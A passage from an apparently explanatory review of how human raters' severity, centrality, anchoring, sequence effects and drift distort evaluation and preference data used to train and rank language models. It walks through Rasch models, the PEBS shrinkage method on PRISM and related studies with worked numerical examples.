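The rater with the most widely spaced thresholds is the central one. This rater gives a 7 only to summaries good enough to pass a threshold of 5, and few are. The index is therefore right, and the sentence about compression is wrong. *Measuring Rater Centrality Effects in Writing Assessment* (Eckes and Jin, 2021), which Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish cite for the index, also treats a wider spread as a sign of centrality.

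However, the index is a standard deviation, so it doesn't depend on the order of the thresholds. If we reverse the middle row's thresholds, so that the step from 1 to 2 has a threshold of 2.5 and the step from 6 to 7 has one of −2.5, the standard deviation is still 1.7, but a rater with these thresholds would give an average summary a 1 or a 7 about 90% of the time. Estimated thresholds can be out of order when a rater seldom uses some of the categories, and most of these raters seldom used some of the lower ones. A large value is therefore evidence of centrality only if the thresholds are in order or the rater's scores visibly cluster in the middle.

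Small samples add to the problem. In *Detecting Rater Centrality Effects in Performance Assessments*, Jin and Eckes (2022) simulated raters with known centrality and tested how well several indices ranked them by it. The threshold index was among the better ones, particularly with many examinees and scoring criteria. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish had only four criteria and, for some combinations of rater and system, very few summaries. However, Eckes and Jin cite a simulation in which the index worked very well even when most raters had not scored most of the work.

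A simpler model gives all raters the same thresholds and multiplies them by one centrality weight per rater. The three rows of the table correspond to weights of 0.5, 1 and 2. Eckes and Jin fitted this model to two German writing assessments. Severity and centrality were moderately correlated in one and uncorrelated in the other, so severity predicts a rater's centrality poorly. Allowing for centrality also changed the ranking of examinees. In related data that Jin and Eckes describe, it moved writers by about five places on average and speakers by about three.

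### The severe, the lenient and Rater 10

Most of the 15 raters had severities near zero. Raters 02, 06 and 08 were consistently lenient, and Raters 04, 10 and 12 were mostly severe. Rater 10 also had very large threshold spreads for many systems, which is a sign of a central rater. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish single out Rater 10 for closer examination, but they warn that many of the centrality estimates are based on small samples and may be noisy. For practical use, they suggest flagging the top and bottom 2.5% of raters on each index, which in a pool of 15 is less than one rater in total.

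The three severe raters, 04, 10 and 12, are also the three whose scores did not cluster at 7, which makes the diagnosis of Rater 10 more believable. But the model measures severity relative to the other raters, so if most of them gave 7s too freely, the few who followed the scoring guide would look severe. OpenAI's researchers scored a small set of summaries themselves before they wrote the instructions. Comparing the raters' scores with researcher scores like these would show whether the three were too harsh or were applying the guide correctly.

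Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish then ranked the systems by the raw mean of the four scores, by a partial credit model (which converts scores to logits but has no rater terms), and by the many-facet model. The table shows the four systems whose ranks changed, with the raw means for overall quality that Stiennon and colleagues had published.

| Model | Raw mean, overall quality | Place among models, raw mean of four scores | Place after many-facet correction |
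|---|---|---|---|
| T5, trained on news | 5.92 | 1st | 3rd |
| 6.7B supervised, trained on news | 5.40 | 2nd | 4th |
| 6.7B human feedback, trained on Reddit | 5.25 | 3rd | Top two |
| 1.3B human feedback, trained on Reddit | 4.86 | Below 3rd | Top two |

After correction, both human-feedback models also scored above the human-written summaries, which had a raw mean of 5.54. Models with no training in summarisation stayed near the bottom under every method. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that some systems had looked strong only because their raters were lenient, and others had looked weak because their raters were unusually harsh or unusually prone to using the middle of the scale. They note that Rater 10, who was harsh and favoured the middle of the scale, was among the raters of the human-feedback model with 6.7 billion parameters.

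In the threshold example, an excellent summary of quality 3 gets an average score of 5.5 from the central rater. The same average from the ordinary rater would indicate a quality of only about 1.55. If the central rater has those thresholds, the model correctly adjusts its estimate of the summary's quality upward.

But a change this large is hard to explain by severity. On overall quality, the 1.3B human-feedback model scored 1.06 points below T5. Suppose severe raters score 1.9 points lower than mild ones, as in the worked example. Severity alone could then produce that deficit only if severe raters' share of the records was more than 50 percentage points higher for the human-feedback model than for T5. That is implausible if most raters did score all 19 summaries of an article, because a severe rater would then have lowered every system's scores alike. Each record includes a rater ID, so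 anyone can count the shares.

Part of the change also appeared before the analysis took raters into account. The 6.7B human-feedback model had already overtaken the supervised news model in the partial credit results. The partial credit model does not include rater severity or rater thresholds, so this part of the change must have another cause, such as the conversion to logits or fitting each system separately.

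### Can scores from separate fits be ranked together?

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the many-facet model 19 times, once per system. Each fit has its own zero point, as unconnected groups of raters do. The ranking depends on the convention used to set each zero, which the paper does not state.

If each fit sets the average quality to zero, every system has the same average and no ranking is possible. The published averages differ, so the convention must have been another one. A common choice is to set the average severity of the raters to zero. In that case:

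estimated quality = true quality − average severity of the raters in that fit

Two systems with the same true quality of 1 can get different estimates. If the first has raters with severities −1 and 0 and the second has raters with severities 0 and 1, their estimated qualities are 1.5 and 0.5. This difference comes entirely from the raters and is the bias the model is supposed to remove. If the same 15 raters appear in every fit and are equally severe on every system, the zero points match apart from estimation error, and the ranking may be sound. But the raters' estimated severities varied from system to system, which may reflect noise, a shifting zero point, or real differences in how raters treated different kinds of summary.

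The unit of measurement can also differ between systems, because Rater 10's thresholds came from a separate, often small sample for each one. If the estimated spread is too wide by chance, the same above-average scores translate into a higher estimated quality, as the step from 1.55 to 3 in the example shows. This error could move a system that depended heavily on Rater 10 up several places.

Perfect scores also make the quality of the strongest systems harder to estimate. If a summary's only rater gave it four 7s, the scores set no upper limit on its quality, and a higher estimate always fits them better. Software has to impose a finite value, often through shrinkage. As a result, systems with many perfect scores, probably including T5, may fall relative to the others.

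The raters within each fit were also weakly linked. The 371 summaries with more than one rater average about 20 per system. Connecting 15 raters through pairs takes at least 14 such summaries, so even in the best case each link would rest on only one or two. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish consider the linkage sufficient, partly because several raters scored different summaries of the same article. But those summaries came from different systems, so they cannot link raters in a fit of a single system. Without enough links, severity estimates depend on the assumption that all raters received equally good summaries.

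A single model of all the data would avoid the separate zero points. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried one with an extra term for each system, but could not estimate it because of what they call identification issues. One likely reason is that every summary belongs to exactly one system, so an analyst cannot separate a system's term from the average quality of its summaries. The analyst can avoid this problem by leaving out the system term, estimating one quality per summary and one severity per rater across all the data, and then averaging the qualities by system.

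Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted a joint model of this type to SummEval, a dataset of 1,600 news summaries from 16 systems. Three experts and five crowd workers had scored the summaries on four 1-to-5 scales. The model had no system term, and its quality estimates had a reliability of 0.86, where 1 would mean no measurement error. A joint fit across many systems is therefore feasible when the ratings overlap enough, but some raters can still be more informative than others. When Cong and colleagues dropped the crowd workers, the rank correlation between the model's quality estimates and those from a panel of larger language models rose from 0.41 to 0.69.

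Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also checked the assumption that the four scales measure a single quality. The scales were highly consistent, with an average alpha of 0.85, where 1 is the maximum. But the raters' offsets alone would produce some of that consistency, and the guide may add to it by telling raters that overall quality can include the other three scales. The paper describes the results as "a proof-of-concept rather than a definitive measurement analysis" and calls for a larger sample with more scales. That description fits the ranking, but the finding that the raters differed is better supported because it also shows in their raw score distributions.

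### What overlap would settle the ranking?

The existing data are enough to test, without a Rasch model, whether rater severity caused T5's lead in the raw means. Whenever one rater scored both T5's summary and a human-feedback summary of the same article, subtracting the second score from the first cancels the rater's offset. The average of these differences shows which system did better. If T5 still leads clearly, rater severity did not cause its lead. Centrality may shrink the differences, but it should not reverse them.

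A joint model could use all the records. Fifteen raters form 105 possible pairs, so 371 doubly scored summaries provide three or four per pair on average. That is not much data, but it is much better than 20 summaries per system, and raters who scored several systems would link those systems to each other. The rater IDs would also show whether shared summaries connect all the raters.

New data could improve on this with little extra work. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend three to five raters per output, with overlap across the whole pool. With 6,312 evaluations, three raters per summary would leave about 110 summaries per system. A design with fewer repeat ratings would have all raters score a small common set and assign each remaining summary to one rater. OpenAI did something similar for its comparisons, where Stiennon and colleagues drew about 10–20% of each rater's questions from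 a shared pool. The 15 raters here averaged 421 evaluations each, so a 10% share would be 42 summaries, or about two from each system.

The common set should include every system because raters may not be equally severe on all of them. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) lists constant severity among the unrealistic assumptions of commonly used models. For instance, a rater who dislikes summaries that copy whole sentences from the article might be severe on lead-3 but not on the human-feedback models. If all 15 raters score the same lead-3 summaries, that rater's scores can be seen to differ from the others'. Two summaries per system would reveal only large differences of this kind, and measuring smaller ones would take a larger common set.

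## Correcting 1,394 raters on a 0–100 scale

Fifteen summary raters with little overlap are too few to show how well a correction for rater habits works. PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,500 people scored the responses of 21 language models, allows a much larger test. Raj used it to estimate an offset and a slope for each of 1,394 raters. Correcting for these made the raters' other scores easier to predict. But the correction cannot change which response the reward model scores higher, and it may treat differences in values as differences in scale use.

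### What PRISM records

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) collected scores from raters born in 75 countries, who wrote their own prompts and usually held six conversations: two on any subject, two about their values and two on controversial topics. Up to four models, instructed to stay within 50 words, answered the first prompt of each conversation. The rater scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The highest-scoring model then continued the conversation and gave two responses at each turn for the rater to score. The software stored slider positions as scores from 1 to 100 but hid the numbers from raters to avoid anchoring. The dataset has 68,371 scored responses, or about 46 per rater.

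Each rater has a stable, pseudonymous ID, so an analyst can collect all of one person's scores. The 0–100 scale avoids most of the ties that rounding creates on a seven-point scale. Kirk and colleagues gave raters no guidelines on what makes a response good, because they wanted to record subjective preferences. They acknowledge that the scores are less comparable between people than rankings are.

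Rater offsets are hard to estimate from PRISM because the raters chose their own prompts, so few of them scored the same responses, and responses were not randomly assigned to raters. Kirk and colleagues found that refusals lowered scores, so a rater who asks about subjects that models avoid may have a low average without being severe.

### How PEBS estimates a rater's offset and slope

Raj's method, PEBS (per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage), gets around the missing overlap by using a reward model's prediction in place of quality. Raj first trained the reward model on 21,474 PRISM pairs from 1,113 raters. On pairs from 278 other raters, it predicted 64% of the choices correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, so its predictions are a rough stand-in for quality.

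The second step takes every rater with at least six scores and fits a straight line by least squares:

score = slope × predicted reward + offset + noise

A line fitted to a handful of scores depends heavily on luck, so the third step shrinks each rater's offset and slope toward the average:

shrunk estimate = w × rater's own estimate + (1 − w) × average estimate, where w = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² is the true variance between raters, and V is the variance that chance adds to one rater's estimate. The fitted values vary more than the true ones because each contains some chance error. Raj estimates τ² by subtracting the average V from the variance of the fitted values. If the result is negative, Raj sets τ² to zero, which gives every rater the average.

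For an offset, V is the noise variance divided by the number of ratings. Suppose the offsets have a variance of 100 and the noise has a variance of 400. The average rater's offset is 60, and one rater's own estimate is 80:

| Ratings | V | Weight on the rater's own estimate | Shrunk offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 0.5 | 70 |
| 16 | 25 | 0.8 | 76 |
| 64 | 6.25 | 0.94 | 78.8 |

PRISM's actual values are close to these. Raj estimates an offset variance of 115.7 and a noise standard deviation of 23.5 points, which gives a weight of 0.46 after 4 ratings, 0.77 after 16 and 0.91 after 46.

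Slopes are harder to estimate. The V for a slope is the noise variance divided by the product of the number of ratings and the variance of the predicted rewards, so the estimate is imprecise when a rater has read only responses with similar predicted rewards.

Raj also centres the predicted rewards by subtracting each rater's average predicted reward. A least-squares line fitted to centred values has an offset equal to the rater's average score. A high offset in PEBS could therefore mean either that the rater is lenient or that they received better responses. Shared items or random assignment would solve this problem.

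### How much the correction helps

To test the method, Raj repeatedly fitted the lines to four fifths of each rater's scores and predicted the remaining fifth. The table shows the typical error (root mean squared error) in points.

| Correction | Error | Compared with one common line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.13 | 6.3% worse |
| One common line for all raters | 25.52 | – |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 | 7.02% better |
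| Separate lines with shrinkage (PEBS) | 23.33 | 8.58% better |

Most of the improvement comes from giving each rater a separate line. Shrinkage adds another 0.4 points and does better than separate lines alone for 77.3% of raters.

Even so, most of the error remains. Cutting the typical error by 8.58% cuts the squared error by about 16%, and the gain could not have been much larger. The common line's squared error is 25.52², or about 651. Subtracting the estimated offset variance of 115.7 leaves about 536, or a typical error of 23.1 points, and PEBS already comes close to that. The rest is disagreement and inconsistency that a rater's average score cannot explain.

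Correcting offsets alone reduced the error by 7.46%, and correcting slopes alone by 0.74%. The gain from offsets remained even when Raj shuffled the rewards to make them uninformative, as one would expect if the offset is just the rater's average score. Only the slopes depend on an informative reward model.

Raj repeated the test on PluriHarms, in which 100 raters scored the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Every rater scored every prompt, so differences between their averages cannot come from the prompts. PEBS reduced the error by 9.66%, which supports the view that much of the variation in PRISM's offsets also comes from the raters. However, on PluriHarms, correcting only the offsets or only the slopes made predictions worse, so offsets do not always dominate as they do in PRISM.

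PEBS starts to beat the common line at about five ratings per rater, while separate lines without shrinkage need about 20 to do so. With three ratings per rater, PEBS does worse than the common line. Raj recommends using the common line until a rater has given five ratings.

Demographic information offers little help in guessing a new rater's offset. Raj tested age, gender, region, education, political orientation and fluency in English as predictors of both offset and slope. Only the link between gender and offset remained significant after an adjustment for the number of tests, and gender explained 1.8% of the variance in offsets.

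PEBS also made predictions worse for 392 raters, or 28.1% of the total. Shrinkage reduces the average error by treating extreme estimates as partly due to chance, which is wrong for a rater who really is extreme. The method pulls estimates hardest toward the average for the raters with the fewest scores. Raj warns that these raters may come disproportionately from underrepresented groups and recommends checking for this.

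The size of the gain depends on how the test splits the data. When Raj used each rater's earlier scores to predict later ones, the gain was 7.55%. When the test held out whole conversations, it fell to 5.88%, almost a third below the main result. Scores from the same conversation share a topic and usually a model, so they help predict each other for reasons unrelated to the rater's general habits. 5.88% is therefore the better guide to how PEBS would do on a new conversation. On the same test, P-GenRM, a competing method that groups raters into learned types, reached 8.13% but needed more computation for each prediction.

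### Where the method fails

Raj also applied PEBS to HelpSteer2, which does not identify its raters, so he treated the dataset's five attributes, such as coherence and verbosity, as five raters. Starting from four base models, Raj trained reward models to predict a single attribute and measured how much PEBS changed the error in predicting coherence.

| Base model | Change in error, trained on coherence | Change in error, trained on verbosity |
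|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium-14B | −42% | −43% |
| Mistral-Small-22B | −20% (statistically uncertain) | −42% |
| Yi-1.5-34B | +110% | −43% |
| Llama-3-8B | +171% | −43% |

The error more than doubled for Yi and nearly tripled for Llama. Both reward models predicted almost the same coherence for every response. A slope fitted to nearly constant predictions is unreliable, which may explain the larger errors, though Raj treats the narrow spread as a warning sign rather than a proven cause. A developer can check the spread before applying any correction.

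This result has limited relevance to people because attributes are not raters. With real raters, PEBS reduced the error for all three reward models that Raj tested on PRISM and PluriHarms, including one from the Llama family.

The failure on MultiPref, where raters compared two responses on a five-point scale, is more relevant. Raj derived a formula that uses the variances and the number of ratings per rater to predict the gain from PEBS, so that a developer can decide after a small pilot whether the method is worth using. The formula was accurate to within 0.2 percentage points on four datasets with continuous scores, but on MultiPref it predicted a gain of 17.96% and the actual gain was 0.47%. Raj attributes the error to PEBS's assumption that offsets, slopes and noise are normally distributed, which does not fit five ordered categories.

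Thresholds suit such data better. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trains reward models on the seven levels of preference strength in HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. Along with the rewards, the model learns six thresholds that determine how large a difference in reward must be before a rater calls one response "significantly worse" or "significantly better". But all raters share the same thresholds. A version of PEBS for ordered categories would need to estimate thresholds for each rater, as the many-facet Rasch model can, and then shrink them.

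### Why the winning response stays the same

Suppose the reward model predicts a reward of 1.0 for response A and 0.5 for response B. For a rater with a slope of 20 and an offset of 50, PEBS predicts scores of 70 and 60. For a rater with a slope of 4 and an offset of 75, it predicts 79 and 77. A leads by 10 points for the first rater and 2 for the second, and it would score higher than B with any positive slope.

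PEBS therefore cannot improve pair accuracy, the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the rater's preferred response higher. On PRISM, pair accuracy was 0.6834 both before and after the correction. One of the 1,394 raters had a slightly negative slope after shrinkage, which reverses the order of the scores, but the figure stayed the same. For the same reason, PEBS cannot raise a reward model's score on RewardBench or change which response a system keeps when it generates several and picks the one with the highest reward.

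The correction can still affect training that uses the size of a reward. In the Bradley–Terry model, a slope of 2 doubles a reward difference of 1, which raises the predicted chance that the higher-reward response wins from 73% to 88% and changes the loss. Raj found that PEBS reduced the average Bradley–Terry loss on held-out pairs by 5.7%, though the loss on a typical pair barely changed. Raj attributes the gain to a minority of raters with unusual offsets, but the slopes are a more likely cause because an offset cancels when the same rater's line corrects both responses.

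A developer training a regression model on pooled scores could first subtract each rater's estimated offset. The 8.58% figure is for a different use of PEBS, predicting a rater's own scores.

Raj also reports an experiment with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses the reward values themselves. Training with the uncorrected reward collapsed once the language model had moved a certain distance from its starting point, but training with the corrected reward did not.

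### Relabelling the pairs and retraining

In a separate experiment, Raj used the corrected rewards to relabel PRISM's preference pairs, then trained new language models on them with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO adjusts a language model on chosen and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Pair accuracy for raters left out of training rose by 8.81 percentage points with Llama-3-8B in a single run, and by an average of 12.90 points with Mistral-7B over seven runs. These gains are possible despite the invariance of pair accuracy, because a model trained on new labels can rank responses differently.

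The gains are large, but they are weak evidence that correcting for rater habits helps. When one rater scored both responses in a pair, the corrected and uncorrected rewards rank the same response higher. Relabelling such a pair changes its label only if the reward model's ranking differs from the rater's, and the uncorrected reward would have produced the same change. The benefit may come from replacing noisy human choices with the reward model's more consistent rankings. Training another model on pairs relabelled with the uncorrected reward would show how much of the gain remains without the correction.

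### Scale use or real preference?

The main objection to PEBS is that correcting its slopes may remove real preferences. According to Raj, most of the variation in slopes on PRISM comes from differences in values between raters rather than from rating noise.

The formula for a least-squares slope shows how this can happen:

slope = correlation between scores and rewards × (spread of scores / spread of rewards)

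If predicted rewards have a standard deviation of 1, a rater whose scores have a standard deviation of 8 points and a correlation of 0.5 with the rewards has a slope of 4. A rater with a standard deviation of 20 points and a correlation of 0.2 has the same slope. The first rater squeezes their scores into a narrow range, while the second uses much more of the scale but often favors responses with low predicted rewards. PEBS treats the two slopes alike, although an analyst could tell the raters apart by checking the spread and correlation separately.

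This does no harm if the aim is to predict a rater's future scores, since the prediction works the same way whatever the cause of the slope. But if a developer replaces the raters' scores with the predictions, the second rater's distinctive tastes disappear, because the predictions for every rater with a positive slope follow the common reward model's ranking. Rescaling the actual scores would instead exaggerate those tastes, since stretching the second rater's scores to match an average slope of 8 would double their standard deviation to 40 points.

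PRISM's raters appear to want different things. Kirk and colleagues found that people's preferences differed even within groups of nearly identical prompts, such as "Does God exist?" In their US sample, the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a rater's first choice when shown with three other random models.

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, prove that choices alone cannot fully separate bias from preference. Their method gives each rater a bias toward a chosen attribute, such as length:

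P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + bias × (d(A) − d(B)))

Here d is 1 for a response with the attribute and 0 for one without it. If every rater's bias falls by 1 and the reward of every long response rises by 1, all predicted choices stay the same. When raters share enough comparisons, the data show which raters favour length more than others, but not whether length is a good quality that everyone recognises or a bias that everyone has. This ambiguity matters, unlike the one in Fisher's crop-trial model, because the shift changes the rewards of only the long responses and so changes what the trained model learns to write.

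Ferrara and colleagues call the choice between these readings a normative decision. By default, their method keeps the attribute as common as it was in the model before training. They tested it on 30,847 judgments from 227 raters in MultiPref. Ordinary DPO made the model's responses longer, and their method removed about half the increase without lowering judged quality.

A rater can also lose influence by holding a minority view. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) assume that every comparison has one true answer: A is better, B is better or they tie. They estimate how often each rater gives each label for each true answer. These estimates can reveal a rater who calls too many pairs ties, the equivalent of centrality in comparisons. The method then infers the true answers from all the raters' labels and gives less weight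 to pairs on which reliable raters disagree. A person with consistent but unusual values therefore looks unreliable and loses influence, although Huang and colleagues say they don't mean to impose a single objectively correct answer.

Giving raters models tuned to their own choices is a more direct test of whether their differences are real preferences. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of the PRISM raters two years later for a blind test. On a 0–100 scale, these raters scored a model trained on everyone's PRISM preferences 4.33 points above the original model. They scored a version that also learned from their individual preferences 5.78 points above the original, so personal tuning added only about 1.5 points. Either raters mostly wanted the same things, or a few dozen scores per person are too few to learn their individual preferences. Most raters (92%) agreed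 that what they wrote in 2023 about how AI should behave still reflected their preferences.

### Ratings with no stable preference behind them

Some ratings may reflect neither how a rater uses the scale nor what the rater values. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about. One PRISM rater gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same reply to "Hello", which was a greeting and an offer of help. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a rater gave scores at least 15 points apart to identical responses from the same model to the same prompt. They judged that 25 of these involved content on which nobody would have a real preference, such as greetings. In another 14, the rater seemed to have formed a view on the spot. For example, one rater scored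 the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54. The answer could seem either balanced or evasive.

These classifications rest on the researchers' judgment, and there may be simpler explanations. Four of the nine PRISM examples in the paper include a score of exactly 50. If the slider started in the middle, some raters may never have moved it. The paper also gives conflicting estimates of how common the problem is. In one analysis, 19.9% of 683 pairs of scores for near-identical prompts differed by at least 15 points, and in another, 54.9% of 43,933 pairs did. The larger set may include different responses to the same prompt, which a rater could reasonably score differently.

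Ghafouri and colleagues then used PluriHarms to test whether inconsistent raters affect group decisions. They grouped prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and compared how much each rater's scores varied within a theme with how much that rater's scores varied within random sets of prompts. For each prompt, they repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote on whether it scored above 50 for harm. They report that filtering out the inconsistent raters flipped the majority label for 18.6% of prompts.

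The results in the paper's appendix suggest a smaller effect than the headline figure. Using only the more consistent half of the raters flipped 17 of PluriHarms's 150 prompts (11.3%), and using only the less consistent half flipped 11. The two counts add up to 18.7% of the prompts, so the headline figure may combine the two experiments.

Severity could explain many of the flips. The more consistent raters scored prompts 13.19 points higher for harm on average, so removing the others leaves a stricter group. A prompt that averages 45 with all raters could rise above 50 with that group, even if none of the removed ratings were meaningless. Repeating the analysis after subtracting each rater's offset would show how many flips remain. The measure of inconsistency is also open to question, because prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. A rater who carefully separates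 mild privacy questions from serious ones would look less consistent than one who gives them all the same score.

PEBS assumes the same noise variance for every rater, so two raters with equally many scores get the same weight on their own offset, even if one is much more erratic. Estimating each rater's noise separately would let the method shrink erratic raters' offsets more. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in inconsistency, so these traits are little help in identifying erratic raters. A direct estimate needs repeated items. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, but say that measuring one person's consistency reliably takes at least 15 to 20 repeats. For a typical PRISM rater with 46 scores, 5–8% would be only two to four repeats.

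## Anchoring and drift during a rating session

A fixed offset, such as the one PEBS estimates, describes how a rater scores on average but misses changes within a session. A number on the screen can pull a score toward it, the preceding responses can shift a score toward or away from their own, and the rater's standards can drift during the session. Each of these effects has its own remedy. Shuffling the responses is the usual precaution, but it doesn't fully correct any of them.

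### A number on the screen

The clearest experiments on displayed numbers come from research on recommender systems, which predict how much someone will like a film or product and often show the prediction before asking for a rating. *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) tested whether seeing the prediction changes the rating.

In the first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it on a five-star scale. The researchers showed most of them a made-up rating of either 1.5 or 4.5 and presented it as a recommender system's prediction for that viewer.

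| When people saw the prediction | Average rating after a 1.5 | Average rating after a 4.5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the episode | 2.78 | 3.48 | 0.70 |
| After the episode | 2.88 | 3.43 | 0.55 |
| Before the episode, from a system "in its early stages" | 2.83 | 3.08 | 0.25 |

People who saw no prediction gave an average rating of 3.22. Showing the prediction after the episode affected ratings about as much as showing it before, so it probably influences how people choose a score rather than how they experience the episode. The gap of 0.25 was not statistically significant, which suggests that people discount a prediction they have reason to distrust.

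A second experiment used real predictions for shows that people had not seen, with some raised or lowered by 1.5 points. Relative to the true prediction, ratings were 0.52 points higher in the raised group than in the lowered group. In a third experiment, 61 people rated jokes beside predictions that the researchers had shifted by various amounts. Each extra point in the displayed prediction raised the rating by 0.35 points on average.

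People differed greatly in how far they followed the number. In the joke experiment, the correlation between the shift and a person's ratings averaged 0.37 but ranged from −0.27 to 0.87. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* explores adjusting ratings after people submit them. But an adjustment based on the average person would overcorrect those who ignored the number and undercorrect those who followed it closely.

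The same thing could happen in AI labelling if the software shows a rater the reward model's predicted score or another rater's score. If the prediction is 1.5 points too high and the rater responds like the average person who rated jokes, the new label will be about half a point too high. The next reward model then learns part of the previous one's error. Hiding these scores from raters prevents this.

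### The response that came before

A preceding response can affect the next score in two opposite ways. In assimilation, the score moves toward the preceding response, so a good response benefits the one after it. In contrast, the score moves away, and an average response looks poor after an excellent one. A small addition to the simple rating model covers both:

score = quality + c × (previous quality − 4)

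A positive c produces assimilation and a negative c produces contrast. Suppose a response has quality 4 and the rater has no offset and a slope of 1:

| Preceding response | Score with contrast (c = −0.25) | Score with assimilation (c = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong (quality 7) | 4 − 0.75 = 3.25, rounded to 3 | 4 + 0.75 = 4.75, rounded to 5 |
| Weak (quality 1) | 4 + 0.75 = 4.75, rounded to 5 | 4 − 0.75 = 3.25, rounded to 3 |

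The same rater gives the same response a 3 or a 5, depending only on what came before it.

When people in a laboratory identify tones by loudness or lines by length, their answers lean toward the item just before and away from items further back (contrast). Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, found clear evidence of both effects across three crowdsourced datasets. Vinson, Dale and Jones (2019), in *Decision contamination in the wild*, found contrast in more than six million Yelp and Amazon reviews, though reviewers choose what to review and when, so the order of their ratings isn't random. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) gives weaker evidence of contrast, a comment from one rater who felt more sensitive to objectivity after several highly subjective texts and tended to score the next ones as less subjective.

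A developer therefore has to test for the direction rather than assume it. Mathur and colleagues used autocorrelation, the correlation between successive scores. Autocorrelation can be positive without any carry-over, because a lenient rater's high scores follow other high scores, and a slowly drifting rater's scores are also close to the ones before them. Subtracting each rater's average removes the leniency but introduces a slight negative correlation, about −0.05 for a rater with 20 scores.

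A cleaner test is possible if each rater saw the responses in random order. The analyst estimates the preceding response's quality from other raters' scores and checks whether it predicts the current score. Random order makes the qualities of successive responses unrelated, so a consistent relationship must come from the preceding response's influence on the current rating. Any preference dataset with random ordering would allow this test if it included rater IDs, the order of presentation and enough responses scored by several raters.

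Mozer, Pashler and colleagues (2010), in *Improving Human Judgments by Decontaminating Sequential Dependencies*, tried to remove the influence of recent trials on people's judgments. They asked people to estimate lengths, then used a statistical model to infer each person's underlying impression from their current estimate and the recent history. This reduced the error in the judgments by over 20%.

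The researchers knew the true lengths in their task and could fit the correction to them, but AI labelling has no comparable measure of response quality. A correction with the wrong sign also makes scores less accurate. Suppose an analyst assumes contrast and adds 0.75 to the score of every response that follows a strong one. If the rater actually assimilates, a response that should score 4 gets 4.75, and the correction raises it to 5.5, doubling the error from 0.75 to 1.5.

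### The mix of responses in a batch

Raters also adjust to the whole set of items they see. The psychologist Allen Parducci proposed in 1965 that people follow two rules when they sort items into categories. They divide the range between the worst and the best item into equal parts, and they try to use every category equally often. The result is a compromise between the two. Pollock, in *Theories of Contextual Judgement*, writes this range-frequency account as:

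judgment = w × R + (1 − w) × F

R = (item's quality − lowest quality) / (highest quality − lowest quality)

F = (item's rank − 1) / (number of items − 1)

Rank 1 is the worst item, and experiments suggest a w of about 0.5. The judgment runs from 0 to 1, so on a 1–7 scale the score is 1 + 6 × judgment. The table applies the formula to a response of quality 4 in three batches of five:

| Qualities of the other four responses | R | F | Judgment | Score |
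|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 7 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 4.75 |
| 1, 5, 6, 7 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 3.25 |
| 3, 5, 6, 7 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.5 |

The response's rating drops by a point and a half when most of the responses around it are strong, and by more when the worst response in the batch is a 3 instead of a 1. Similarly, as language models improve, very bad responses may disappear from the labelling queue, and raters may begin to give low scores to responses they would have called average a year earlier. A regression model trained on both years would then learn from scores given under two different standards.

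Asking for comparisons may not avoid this entirely. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* reports two experiments in which changing how often blue items appeared moved the boundary of what people called blue, by about as much as range-frequency theory predicts. The mix of colours also affected a further task, in which people judged how similar the colours were without naming any category. The mix may therefore change what people perceive, not only the category they choose, although judging colours is very different from judging the quality of a paragraph.

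### Slow drift

A study presented at the 2024 *Conference on Foundations and Advances of Machine Learning in Official Statistics*, held by Germany's federal statistical office (Destatis), found an example of drift. Each rater labelled one batch of 50 tweets for hate speech and offensive language, using one of five versions of the task. In all five versions, raters were less likely to apply either label to tweets that came later in the batch.

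The tweets were randomly assigned to batches, so the later ones should not have been milder on average. The raters may have grown tired and stopped looking closely, or grown used to the language and raised their threshold for calling it offensive. They may also have learned the task and stopped labelling harmless tweets as offensive. The falling rate fits all of these explanations, and only trusted labels for the same tweets could show whether the raters were getting worse or better.

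PRISM gives an indirect hint of how much raters drift when scoring AI responses. Raj's correction lost only a little of its benefit when it used raters' earlier scores to predict later ones, so most of the rater differences it corrected for persisted. The small loss could come from drift or from the change of topic between conversations.

### The rater-state hypothesis

A long session could change which responses a rater prefers, as well as how high the rater scores them. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* hypothesises that raters who work for long periods under stress or with distressing material begin to favour responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support over responses that move on to advice. This shift would affect both comparisons and ratings.

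The paper gives an example of how such a shift could reach a trained model. Suppose 20% of the labels come from strained raters, and strain raises their chance of choosing the supportive response by 15 percentage points. If the two responses would otherwise be chosen equally often, the supportive one is chosen 53% of the time. A Bradley–Terry reward model that fits this exactly scores the supportive response higher by log(0.53 / 0.47), or 0.12.

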